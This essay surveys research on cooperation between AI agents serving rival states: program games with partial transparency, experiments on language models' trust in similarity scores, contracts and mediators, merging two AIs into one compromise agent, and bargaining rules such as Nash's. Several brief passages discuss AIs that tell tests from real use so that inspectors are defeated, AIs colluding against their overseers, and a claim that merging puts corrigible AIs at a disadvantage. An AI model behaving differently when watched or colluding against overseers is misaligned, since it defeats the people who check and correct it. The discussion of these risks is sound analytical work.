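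Suppose each player chooses a threshold for its agent. Each agent then receives a signal, which is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. It cooperates if the signal is no greater than its own threshold. If both players choose a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate. If A lowers its threshold to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1, so A's agent cooperates 80 per cent of the time and B's agent 90 per cent. In the version of the game that Oesterheld and colleagues used, a lone defector gets 4, and A's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9. If a lone defector got 5, as elsewhere in this discussion, A's average payoff would rise to 3.08, so A would gain by lowering its threshold. A noisy signal can therefore protect an agreement only if the gain from defecting alone is small enough.

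Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a single number measuring how different two agents are can, with the right measure, sustain every bargain that full transparency can. The number can also make it easier to choose a bargain. Agents that treat each other differently are not similar, so in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma a sensible measure favours equal terms. When networks were trained to use the number, those that started from random settings generally ended up defecting. Networks that had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves, and to defect against random opponents, reached partial cooperation.

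Duclaux and colleagues built a more general model of partial transparency. A program receives a belief instead of its opponent's code. The belief lists the programs the opponent might be running and the probability of each. The program adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a set caution level. For example, a version of DupocBot might receive a belief of 70 per cent DupocBot, 20 per cent CooperateBot and 10 per cent DefectBot. It would cooperate with the first two, so the total is 90 per cent, and it cooperates if its caution level is 80 per cent but not if it is 95 per cent. This version can lose to a defector, because it may cooperate when the opponent is DefectBot.

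The simulations used eight hand-written programs. Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. It ranges from 0, when the signal is useless, to 1, when it identifies the program exactly. At a transparency of 0.48, about as much uncertainty remains as if the opponent were one of three equally likely programs.

Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With a caution level of 0.8 and signals based on behaviour, mutual defection was the only stable outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation was also stable, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that act alike tend to get mixed up when signals are based on behaviour, as do programs that are written alike when signals are based on code. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was stable.

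| Caution level | Transparency needed, signals based on behaviour | Transparency needed, signals based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

More cautious programs need more transparency to cooperate, and programs that require certainty need full transparency. Below these levels the populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling. The results assume one answer to the open question about the length of certain proofs. Under the other answer, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. The exact figures come from one small library of programs, so they can't be used to estimate how much two governments would have to reveal.

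In the same paper, Duclaux and colleagues proved a theorem that is easier to apply to real rivals. If each player can change what its program does without changing anything the other side observes, the stable outcomes are those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Inspectors who only run tests on an AI face this problem if the AI can distinguish a test from real use. Duclaux and colleagues were mainly worried about AIs colluding against their overseers, but the same mathematics applies to rivals who want their AIs to cooperate.

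Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues found in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) that language models can also be far too trusting of partial information. Before a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, they told each of nine models how similar it was to its opponent, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six always defected at 0, always cooperated at 100, and switched fully to cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached its highest cooperation rate, 70 per cent, at a score of 80 and stopped cooperating at higher scores.

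In their written reasoning, some models treated the score as the probability *s* that the opponent would make the same choice, and usually assumed that the opponent would otherwise defect. In this version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone cooperator gets 0. Cooperating then earns 2*s* on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is the better choice if *s* is above one half. Philosophers dispute this reasoning because the model's choice does not cause the opponent's.

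The reasoning justifies cooperation only if the score carries real information about the opponent. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised that such a score was meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated at high scores. Claude had stopped cooperating above 80 in the first experiment, but now mostly cooperated at scores of 60 and above. A rival could exploit such agents just by giving them a high score.

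### Contracts and mediators

Tewolde and colleagues also tested contracts and mediators, which let agents bind themselves. Under a contract, players agree to payments that depend on what each of them does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a lone defector might have to pay 3 to the other player, which would deter defection. A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates the decision to it. It might cooperate if both players delegate, and defect if only one does.

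Each agent proposed a contract or a mediator, and the agents voted on the proposals. They then played the game with the winning proposal in place, though they could still reject the contract or decline to use the mediator. For comparison, Tewolde and colleagues also had agents play repeatedly with the same partner, or with changing partners whose past moves they could see. The table gives average results over the four games, on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 100 (everyone cooperates). The last column gives the results after a simulated population had shifted towards the models that earned the most.

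| | Average result | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 7 | 2 |
| Changing partners with visible records | 23 to 32 | not calculated |
| Repeated play with one partner | 59 | 99 |
| Mediator | 70 | 100 |
| Contract | 80 | 100 |

Contracts did better than mediators at first because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, the two weakest models, often failed to delegate to the mediator. The agents were mostly good at drafting terms. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did. The Trust Game, in which the two players have different roles and payoffs, was harder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a working contract 83 per cent of the time, but the other models did so only 50 to 67 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence because it comes from one game, but it may be relevant to rival states, which are also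 seldom in equal positions.

Kundu and colleagues compared these results with cooperation based on measured similarity. When they calculated similarity from the models' answers to moral or personality questions, the agents achieved about 72 per cent of the possible gain, roughly as much as with a mediator. When they used answers to very hard exam questions, on which the models differed widely, the agents defected almost every time.

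The contracts and mediators worked because the software running the experiment enforced them. The agents only had to agree on terms, whereas rival states have no court to enforce what they agree. The results are therefore encouraging for an enforcer AI that both sides already trust, but they do not show how to get one. Tewolde and colleagues left the study of programs that read each other's code to future work, so their ranking does not show how code-reading compares with a contract.

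### From short programs to neural networks

In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games, the agents read programs that Kimi K2 had written, not Kimi K2 itself. This suggests a way around the difficulty of reading neural networks. A state's AI could write a short program and let that program make the decision, and the rival would have to understand only the program and confirm that it was really in control. The method suits a single choice between two actions better than a treaty that requires thousands of judgements, which may not fit into 76 readable lines. Duclaux and colleagues, whose eight programs are simpler still, regard the gap between such programs and large neural networks as a main obstacle to using the theory.

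The stakes in all these games were only points, and little effort went into cheating. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner spent less than $50 on computing for all their experiments. Kimi K2 gained little from deception, but that is weak evidence about what a state could gain by spending millions of dollars looking for a program its rival would misread.

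## What would it mean to merge two AIs into one?

When two AIs read each other's code, both remain in use, and each side must keep trusting that the other is still running the code it showed. A merger would replace them with one AI, the compromise agent, that serves both sides.

### Trade or merge

In Dai's comparison with companies, two companies that trade must keep negotiating and enforcing agreements, while a merged company must keep dealing with managers who act in their own interest. Companies that trade also miss some good deals because each knows things the other does not.

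Two AIs could avoid both kinds of cost by handing all their information and property to a third AI, which would have no separate interests if it really pursued the goals they had agreed on. Dai expected that checking the third AI once, while it was being built, would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

If merging is so much more efficient than trading, a whole society of AIs might merge into one. AIs that cannot merge physically might still rewrite themselves to pursue a common goal, with a trusted third party to confirm that each had done so. Dai noted that this process could stop when only two blocs were left, because no third party would remain. Two rival great powers would face that problem from the start.

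Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017, written about five years earlier) calls such a merger a "values handshake". In it, two superintelligences might each adopt the average of their two value systems before they know which is stronger. Each would exchange an even chance of annihilation for near certainty that its values will survive in diluted form.

*Values handshakes*, a LessWrong reference page, quotes a more detailed example from an essay by Alexander. An AI built by humans wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and an alien AI wants to turn it into thumbtacks. Both know the human-built AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by rewriting themselves as a single AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Compared with dividing the universe, merging would let them use each resource for whichever product it suits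 best without trading, and would prevent a third party from playing them against each other.

### The weighted sum

The usual proposal is for the compromise agent to score each outcome by

*W* = *w*<sub>A</sub>*U*<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub>*U*<sub>B</sub>,

where *U*<sub>A</sub> and *U*<sub>B</sub> are the two original utility functions. The bargaining weights *w*<sub>A</sub> and *w*<sub>B</sub> set how much each party counts, and they add up to 1. Suppose one outcome is worth 10 to A and 2 to B, and another is worth 6 to A and 9 to B. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the first scores 6.8 and the second 7.2, so the agent picks the second. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the scores are 7.6 and 6.9, and it picks the first.

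The weights mean nothing until the parties agree on a scale for their utilities. If A multiplied all its utilities by ten, the new numbers would describe the same preferences, but A would count for ten times as much in the weighted sum. The parties therefore have to negotiate the scale and the weights together.

They could also have considered multiplying the two utilities, or maximising the smaller one. The economist John Harsanyi proved in the 1950s that, under certain assumptions, the combined utility must be a weighted sum of the individual ones. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, states the result for individuals and an impartial observer who ranks outcomes on their behalf. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies it to an AI that serves many people. For a merger, the assumptions are as follows.

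1. Each party ranks uncertain prospects as expected-utility theory requires. Its ranking is complete and consistent, and it meets two further conditions, which *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* sets out. Under *independence*, if one prospect is better than another, mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both does not change which is better. Under *continuity*, no outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else.
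2. The compromise agent ranks prospects in the same way.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for every party, the compromise agent ranks it at least as high.

The theorem also takes for granted that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events.

To see why a sum follows, suppose two prospects are equally good for A and equally good for B. The third assumption requires the compromise agent to rank them equally too, so its score can depend only on the two parties' expected utilities. Now suppose one outcome is worth 10 to A and 0 to B, and another is worth 0 to A and 10 to B. A fair coin toss between them is worth 5 to each party. Because the agent maximises expected utility, its score for the toss lies halfway between its scores for the two outcomes. Any certain outcome worth 5 to each party must get the same score as the toss.

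For every other mixture too, the agent's score must average in the same way as the parties' utilities, and only a weighted sum (plus a constant that affects no choice) does this. Multiplying the utilities fails the test, because the two outcomes would each score 0 and the certain outcome would score 25 instead of 0. According to *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, the second assumption already guarantees that the group has a utility function, so the surprising part of the theorem is that this function must be a sum.

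Mongin notes that Amartya Sen and others objected when Harsanyi used the theorem to defend utilitarianism, the moral theory that the best act is the one that produces the most total welfare. That dispute matters less for a merger, because rivals need terms both will accept, whether or not either thinks them just.

Any policy that cannot be improved for one party without hurting the other maximizes some weighted sum of the two parties' expected utilities. To show this, Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, treat each policy the agent could follow as a point on a graph, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. The agent can also choose at random between any two policies, which adds every point on the line between them, so the set of points has no dents. A straight line can therefore touch any point on the set's outer edge without cutting into the set, and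 the slope of that line gives a pair of weights for which that point has the highest score. But if the edge is flat there, the line touches many points at once, and the weights do not determine which of them the agent will choose.

### Dividing a fixed pie

Alexander's two AIs run into this problem. Suppose they have 100 units of matter, and each unit can make one paperclip or one thumbtack. One AI's utility is the number of paperclips, and the other's is the number of thumbtacks.

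| Paperclips, thumbtacks | Score with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 0 | 60 | 50 |
| 60, 40 | 52 | 50 |
| 50, 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0, 100 | 40 | 50 |

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the compromise agent makes only paperclips. With equal weights, it is indifferent between all divisions and might choose any of them. No pair of weights makes it prefer the 60–40 mix. The thumbtack AI would have had a 40 per cent chance of winning a war, so it would refuse to merge on terms that give it nothing.

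Slepnev proposed that the parties bargain over a lottery instead of a single pair of weights. The lottery might set the weights at 0.51 and 0.49 in favour of paperclips with probability 0.6, and the other way round with probability 0.4. Before the draw, the paperclip AI expects 0.6 × 100 = 60 units and the thumbtack AI expects 40. Each AI has the same odds as it would in a war, but they avoid the destruction. After the draw, the compromise agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

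If the weights are kept close to equal, the lottery decides only near-ties. Suppose some matter could make either one paperclip or two thumbtacks. The agent would still use it for thumbtacks after a draw that favoured paperclips, because 2 × 0.49 is more than 0.51. But the loser of the draw may still get very little, and then has the same motive to back out as a country that loses Dai's die roll, so both sides would have to hand over their resources before the draw.

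Flat edges are common when the parties can pay each other. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* points out that the edge becomes completely flat if both parties have enough of a resource they can use for these payments.

The edge is curved when each party values additional units less and less. If each AI's utility were the square root of its share, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would produce a division of about 69 to 31, and weights of 0.55 and 0.45 would produce 60 to 40. A lottery would then be a poor substitute, because the paperclip AI would value a certain 60 per cent of the universe at √0.6, or about 0.77, but a 60 per cent chance of the whole at only 0.6. A reader of Alexander's story argued that an AI without such diminishing returns has much less reason to negotiate, because it would prefer a 50.001 per cent chance of the whole universe to a guaranteed half.

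Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, suggested changing the utility functions slightly so that the edge always curves. Suppose the AIs agreed to treat the whole universe as worth 95 to either of them instead of 100, with the reduction for smaller shares proportional to the square of the share. Weights of about 0.505 and 0.495 would then give the 60–40 division. But the division is very sensitive to the weights. Raising the first weight from 0.5 to 0.526 would move the agent from an even division to making only paperclips.

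In September 2008, Dai described a case in which dividing the universe cannot satisfy both AIs. One AI gets 1 if at least 60 per cent of the universe becomes paperclips, and otherwise 0. The other gets the same for staples. Suppose a merged agent that gave the two goals equal weight would have a 91 per cent chance of reaching the paperclip goal if it tried, and a 90 per cent chance of reaching the staple goal. It would always choose paperclips, so the staple AI would refuse to merge. Both AIs might accept an agent that tossed a coin between the two goals, but an agent that maximises expected utility never prefers a coin toss to the better of its two options. The AIs would therefore want a successor that is irrational by the standard theory.

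Slepnev's lottery avoids this by tossing the coin before the new agent makes any choices, but it still gives one side permanent priority. The researcher Scott Garrabrant goes further and rejects the independence condition, partly because a rational agent should be able to keep its commitments. On this view, preferring the coin toss is not irrational, and the second assumption of Harsanyi's theorem fails.

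### When the parties disagree about the facts

Dai first proposed averaging the two AIs' beliefs as well as their utility functions, but then found an example in which the AIs would refuse to merge on those terms. Two AIs find an alien safe, and each attempt to open it costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of $1 at 2. Each is 90 per cent sure that it knows the combination, but they disagree about what it is. Acting separately, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from its own attempt, which is more than 2, so both try. A merged AI with averaged beliefs would give each combination only a 45 per cent chance. An attempt would then be worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, which is less than 2, so the merged AI would try neither combination. Each AI therefore expects to do better by staying separate.

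Critch showed that the compromise agent should instead judge how well an action serves each party by that party's own beliefs. It should also multiply each party's bargaining weight by the probability that party's beliefs gave to everything the agent has observed so far, given its own actions. In the safe example, such an agent could at least spend A's dollar on A's combination and use the contents for A's goals if the safe opened, and do the same for B, so neither AI would expect to lose by merging.

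Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A gives an event a probability of 0.9 while B gives it 0.1. If the event happens, the effective weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1 in A's favour. If it doesn't, the ratio is 9 to 1 in B's favour. Smaller disagreements add up. If A gives each of ten independent events a probability of 0.6, B gives each 0.5, and all ten happen, A ends up with about six times B's weight.

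In effect, the two parties have made a bet. Critch and Russell illustrate this with Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot that looked at the cake and then applied fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's values could not follow this policy, because it would either give the same person the whole cake whatever its colour or always cut it in half.

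The weights appear to shift only when someone asks what the robot is maximising after it has seen the cake. If the parties choose a complete policy at the start, with a response to every possible observation, fixed weights still lead them to choose the bet, because it scores 27 for each side and the even split scores 20. Dai suggested that AIs which expect to merge would in any case adopt a way of making decisions that a merger wouldn't change.

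Alice and Bob cannot both be right to expect 27, because that adds up to 54 and no division of the cake is worth more than 40 in total. If red and green are in fact equally likely, each gets 15 on average, less than from always sharing. Both sign willingly because each expects 27, but one of them is certain to get no cake. Critch and Russell add the condition that the principals must stay willing to uphold the contract after it has settled the bet. That condition would be hard to meet for a government that has just lost most of its influence because of a bad forecast and can still correct the AI.

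The theorem also assumes the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, but real rivals hide much of what they know. If Alice thinks Bob has seen the cake, she should learn from his confidence instead of betting against it. Critch suggests she might give up some of her weight in exchange for his information. He also warns that parties might misstate their beliefs to get better terms.

### Does merging achieve more than reading code?

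In 2009 Dai conjectured that rivals can reach the same agreements by merging as by reading each other's code. Two AIs that know each other's code are likely to switch to a shared method of making decisions. One could then describe them as a single machine running in two places.

Slepnev and another participant, Benja, worked out a proof in the comments. They modelled a merger as a game in which each player submits a joint plan, with a part for each player, and a fallback strategy for itself. If the two plans match, the players carry out the plan, and otherwise each plays its fallback. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both might submit the plan "both cooperate" with the fallback "defect". They then get 3 each. A player who submits a different plan gets at most 1, because the other player then defects.

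Dai added that the players might still hold back their resources after building the joint machine. They could prevent this by programming the machine to use the fallback whenever either side fails to transfer its resources. If A held back, the machine would control only B's move and would defect, so A would gain nothing.

The proof shows that Tennenholtz's folk theorem for program games also holds for this game. A player who got less than its guaranteed minimum would switch to a strategy that secures it. Fallbacks that hold a dissenter to its minimum can enforce any outcome that gives every player at least its minimum.

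Benja pointed out two complications involving randomness. The first is that the guaranteed minimum can depend on who moves first. In a game where A wins by matching B's choice of heads or tails, A always wins if B has to choose first and A sees the choice. If B can toss a coin instead, A wins only half the time in either order. Von Neumann proved that the order never matters in such two-player contests once random strategies are allowed.

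The second complication is that programs can share a random choice, which the original merger game did not allow. Suppose two rivals want to draw lots for an indivisible prize such as Fearon's throne. If each tosses its own coin to decide whether to claim it, half the time both claim it or neither does. Instead, each player could put a randomly chosen 0 or 1 in its program, and both programs could add the two numbers. If the sum is even, A takes the prize, and otherwise B does. As long as one player has chosen its number fairly, the other cannot influence the result. Slepnev and Benja restored the equivalence by letting a merger's joint plan be a lottery over combinations of moves.

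The two-number trick works only if both players submit their programs at the same time. Dai noted that a player who saw the other's number first could choose a winning number, so the programs would need some cryptographic protection.

The result covers which bargains the two methods can enforce, but not the methods' drawbacks. If a bargain goes badly, two AIs that read each other's code can be separated again, but after a merger neither side has an AI of its own to go back to.

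### Merging without a utility function

All of this mathematics assumes two utility functions, and present AI systems may not have any. One of Dai's critics on LessWrong argued that even an AI that behaves as though it maximises utility might encode its goals in a neural network, in a form that is hard to write down. Another critic thought that talking about AIs merging their utility functions was then little better than talking about humans doing so.

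Dai replied that the AIs could merge without writing their goals down. They could isolate the part of each network that ranks outcomes, then build an agent that maximises a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. To agree on the weights, however, they would probably have to understand what was inside those parts. The ranking may also be so entangled with the rest of the network that nobody can separate it.

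Dai's proposal is very different from averaging two networks' model weights, which developers sometimes do to combine the skills of two versions of a model. Model weights are unrelated to bargaining weights, and averaging them does not average the networks' behaviour. For example, a network with two neurons can return whatever number it receives if the first neuron passes on positive inputs and the second passes on negative ones. A second network with the same neurons in the opposite order behaves identically. But averaging the two networks' weights cancels the opposite signs, so the resulting network returns 0 for every input.

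Averaging two networks' weights works better when both were trained from the same starting model, because their neurons then tend to correspond. Rivals' systems would often have different starting models and even different architectures. Even if the averaging worked, it wouldn't assure either side about which goals the new network pursues, and it wouldn't transfer any resources to that network.

Dai also replied that AIs able to merge should outcompete those that cannot in the long run. If some AIs have utility functions that are easy to separate, and are nearly as intelligent as the rest, they can merge with each other and gain from better coordination. Dai thinks this would also put corrigible AIs at a disadvantage.

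Another participant objected that competition does not always favour cooperation. Animals would suffer much less harm if none of them fought over resources, but evolution often favours those that benefit from others' restraint without showing any themselves. Dai answered that the argument concerned only cooperation with some mechanism to make it mutual, as a merger would have. This prevents free riding if the mechanism works. But competition also needs time and many competitors to select a design, and a contest between two states with a few leading systems each may provide neither. Those states choose their own designs, and they may care more about capability or control than about the ability to merge.

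Two AIs may be able to merge without extracting their old goals. They or their principals could write down a compromise and build a successor to pursue it, much as negotiators draft treaties without knowing anyone's utility function. Each side would have to judge for itself whether the written terms served its interests. Developers would also need a reliable way to give a new AI the goals in the document, and current training methods do not provide one.

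## How could the parties settle the terms of the compromise?

Rivals with a perfect way to enforce a bargain would still have to agree on its terms. Suppose A and B contest 100 units of a resource such as territory or computing power, and each values every unit equally. A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 units by fighting. A therefore expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a war, and B expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30.

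The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if they reach no bargain, here (50, 30) with A's payoff first. A war would waste 20 units, so both sides prefer any split that gives A more than 50 and less than 70 to war. An enforcer AI could hold them to a 51–49 split as firmly as to a 69–31 split.

### Two rules for sharing the gain

The best-known rule, from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), is that the parties should choose the bargain that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. At (60, 40) each side gains 10, and the product is 100. At (55, 45) the gains are 5 and 15, and the product is 75. The Nash solution is therefore (60, 40).

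Nash showed that no other rule meets four conditions.

1. No other available bargain is better for both parties.
2. Changing the scale of one party's utilities does not change the bargain.
3. If the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
4. If some bargains become unavailable, but the one the parties would have chosen remains, they still choose it. Economists call this *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

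The proof that these conditions select the bargain with the highest product starts by rescaling both utilities so that this bargain gives each party a gain of 1. No available bargain can then have gains totaling more than 2. If one did, the parties could agree to a lottery with a small chance of that bargain and otherwise the (1, 1) bargain, and the product of their expected gains would exceed the maximum of 1. All the available bargains therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which no total exceeds 2. In that set, the first and third conditions select (1, 1). By independence, (1, 1) remains the choice when the extra bargains are removed.

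The condition about scale removes one difficulty in merging two AIs. Rescaling A's utilities can change which bargain has the highest weighted sum, but it multiplies every Nash product by the same number, so the same bargain still has the highest product. The parties could use the Nash product to settle on (60, 40), then look for the weights, or the lottery over weights, that would produce it.

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces independence with *monotonicity*. If the options change so that, whatever A demands, B can get at least as much as before, then B should not end up with less. The resulting rule gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. In the example, each could gain at most 20, so each gains half of that, and the result is again (60, 40).

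The two rules give different splits if B's constitution forbids any treaty that leaves B with fewer than 40 units. The Nash solution stays at (60, 40), because that split is still allowed. But the most A can now gain is 10, while B can still gain up to 20. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution therefore makes B's gain twice A's, for a split of about (56.7, 43.3).

Both rules can give odd results. In this case, B does better under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule by ruling out treaties that the parties would not have signed anyway. Under Nash's rule, a party can end up worse off when its options improve. Suppose there is no constitutional ban, and the parties can also run a joint project that leaves each 15 better off than war. Nash's rule selects it. They then discover another project, which would give A a gain of 20 and B a gain of 14. With lotteries between the options, B can now get at least as much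 as before for any gain that A demands. Yet Nash's rule selects the new project, which reduces B's gain from 15 to 14. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule would give each side a gain of about 15.4.

### Arming before the deal

Under either rule, a party that would do better in a war gets a better bargain. Suppose A spends 5 on arms before the talks and raises its chance of winning to 0.7. Not counting that 5, the disagreement point moves to (60, 20) and the Nash split to (70, 30). After paying for the arms, A has 65 instead of 60, even though it never uses them.

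If B can also buy a tenth of a chance for 5, the parties face the following choice. The table gives A's net result first, then B's.

| | B does not arm | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A does not arm | 60, 40 | 50, 45 |
| A arms | 65, 30 | 55, 35 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever the other does, each side gains 5 by arming, but if both arm, each ends up 5 worse off than if neither had. Rivals can therefore start an arms race this year because they expect an enforceable bargain next year. Nash's paper avoided this problem by considering only parties who cannot affect each other without consent.

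Some ways of dividing a stake encourage less arming than others. In *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002) modelled two parties who contest land and divide their labour between producing goods and making guns. They compared three rules for dividing the land: equal gains over war, Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, and "equal sacrifice", under which each party gives up the same amount compared with the best it could have hoped for. When the parties were identical, each got half the land under every rule, but they made the most guns under equal gains and the fewest under equal sacrifice. More guns help a party directly under equal gains, whereas under equal sacrifice they help only by lowering what the rival can hope for.

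The result depends on each extra piece of land being worth less than the last. In the 100-unit example every unit is worth the same, so all three rules give 60–40 before A arms and 70–30 afterwards. When the parties were very different, Anbarci and colleagues sometimes found no rule that was best for both. A later paper, *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, adds trade to the model. With trade, Nash's rule still always leads to some arming, but at least one of the other rules can support peace without arms if the gains from trade are large.

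A rule can leave out military strength altogether only if it binds the parties before they arm. If A and B had merely announced that they would split 55–45 whatever happened, A could still arm, expect to get 60 from a war, and refuse the 55.

### Bluffing, and secrets worth keeping

A party can also improve its terms by lying. If B convinces A that war would cost B nothing, the disagreement point appears to be (50, 40) and the Nash split becomes (55, 45), so B gains 5 without buying weapons. Appearing averse to risk has the opposite effect, because in the model in Rasmusen (2020), *Back to Bargaining Basics*, the more risk-averse player gets the smaller share. But if both sides exaggerate too much, no split will satisfy both, as in Fearon's $100 game.

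Nash avoided this by assuming that each party knows the other's preferences completely. Without such knowledge, even a sensible offer can lead to war, as Fearon's account of private information implies. Suppose A can make only one offer, and B may be weak, as before, or strong enough to cut A's chance of winning to 0.4. A weak B will accept 30 units, but a strong B will accept no less than 50. If A is 80 per cent sure that B is weak, offering 30 is worth 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62 to A, while offering 50 is worth 50. A therefore offers 30, which carries a 20 per cent chance of a war that both would have avoided if A had known B's strength.

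A strong B may choose not to prove its strength if doing so would also expose a weakness. In many models every party reveals how strong it is, because once the strongest have done so, those who haven't are assumed to be weaker, which gives the next strongest a reason to reveal their strength too. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) adapts a model of war in which this doesn't happen. One country has a weak point in one of two places. Its rival would gain from a surprise attack on the right place but would lose more by attacking the wrong one, so it doesn't attack while it has to guess. Inspectors sent to measure the country's army would also find the weak point.

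With the numbers above, if B is strong and proves it, it could expect a Nash split of (40, 60), 10 more than it would get from war. If B would lose more than 10 from a surprise attack, it would do better to keep the inspectors out and fight.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a program that discloses secrets conditionally. B's program reveals B's strength only if A's program commits to disclosing A's secrets and carrying out the agreed bargain, which here would include leaving the weak point alone. Otherwise, B's program discloses nothing and punishes A. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such programs can sustain every efficient bargain, meaning one where neither side can do better without hurting the other, as long as each side does at least as well as it could under punishment. With such programs, private information would no longer make war unavoidable.

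The simplest version recognises only the exact programs it expects, as CliqueBot does. A more flexible version extends ε-grounded FairBot. It usually simulates its partner to see whether the partner will disclose and cooperate, but with a small probability it discloses and cooperates without a full check. A partner can exploit this by cheating, but if that probability is 1 per cent and no player can get more than 100, cheating gains at most about 2.

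The proof assumes that a party can withhold a secret but cannot fake one, that both sides start with the same probabilities for what the other may be hiding, and that each program's commitments are readable and binding. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time met this standard. Reading the code might also reveal the secrets before any condition on their disclosure applied. They suggest storing the secrets separately from the strategy, or sealing copies of both AIs in a box that releases only their decisions.

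A party can also prove its strength more easily than how much it wants something. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't easily measure how much a government would mind losing a province. Dai suggested that AIs able to examine their own utility functions could enter those functions into a formal rule such as Nash's. Each rival would still need evidence that the other's AI really acted on the function it entered.

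### When each side has its own idea of fairness

Even when the parties have no secrets left, they may disagree about which rule is fair. In the case of B's constitution, A can cite Nash and ask for 60, while B can cite Kalai and Smorodinsky and ask for 43.3. Together, the demands exceed the stake by 3.3 units. If neither side yields, they will fight a war that wastes 20 units.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, using a game in which two players each choose between two options. If both choose the first, they get 4 and 1. If both choose the second, they get 2 each, and if their choices differ, they get nothing. A player could defend any of three outcomes in good faith. The first option has the highest total, the second is best for the worse-off player, and a coin toss between them, worth 3 and 1.5 on average,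 has the highest Nash product.

Some demands are harder to defend. If the alternatives were (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial standard would favour the second. Ruling out such demands narrows the dispute but often leaves several reasonable answers.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then had them play together. The agents usually cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, where there is one obvious way to do so. They did slightly worse in a repeated version of the 4–1 game and in a lopsided Coin Game, and much worse if they had learned different standards of fairness. In the lopsided Coin Game, some agents mistook a partner's standard for cheating and punished it.

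Agents did better when they had a list of acceptable standards. If an agent noticed that its partner was following a different standard, it switched to another on its list, and it punished only genuine defection. Coordination then failed only if the two lists had no standard in common. But if one agent will accept either of two standards and its partner will accept only one of them, they settle on the partner's. Each side therefore has a reason to appear inflexible, which can lead to a race to commit first.

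*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposes a way to compromise without rewarding stubbornness. Each party should accept less than it considers its fair share only if, by the same standard, the other side also gets less than its fair share. A would accept less than 60 only if B got less than 40, and B would accept less than 43.3 only if A got less than 56.7. They could agree on (56, 39), leaving 5 units unused. Both would do better than in a war, and B could not have gained by inventing a more selfish standard.

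In the discussion that followed, Stuart Armstrong suggested giving each side exactly what the other thinks fair. The split would then be (56.7, 40), which wastes only 3.3 units. One reader objected that B could then raise its demands and hurt A without losing anything itself, whereas under Yudkowsky's rule B would lose a little too. Neither proposal helps much if the parties' ideas of fairness differ greatly.

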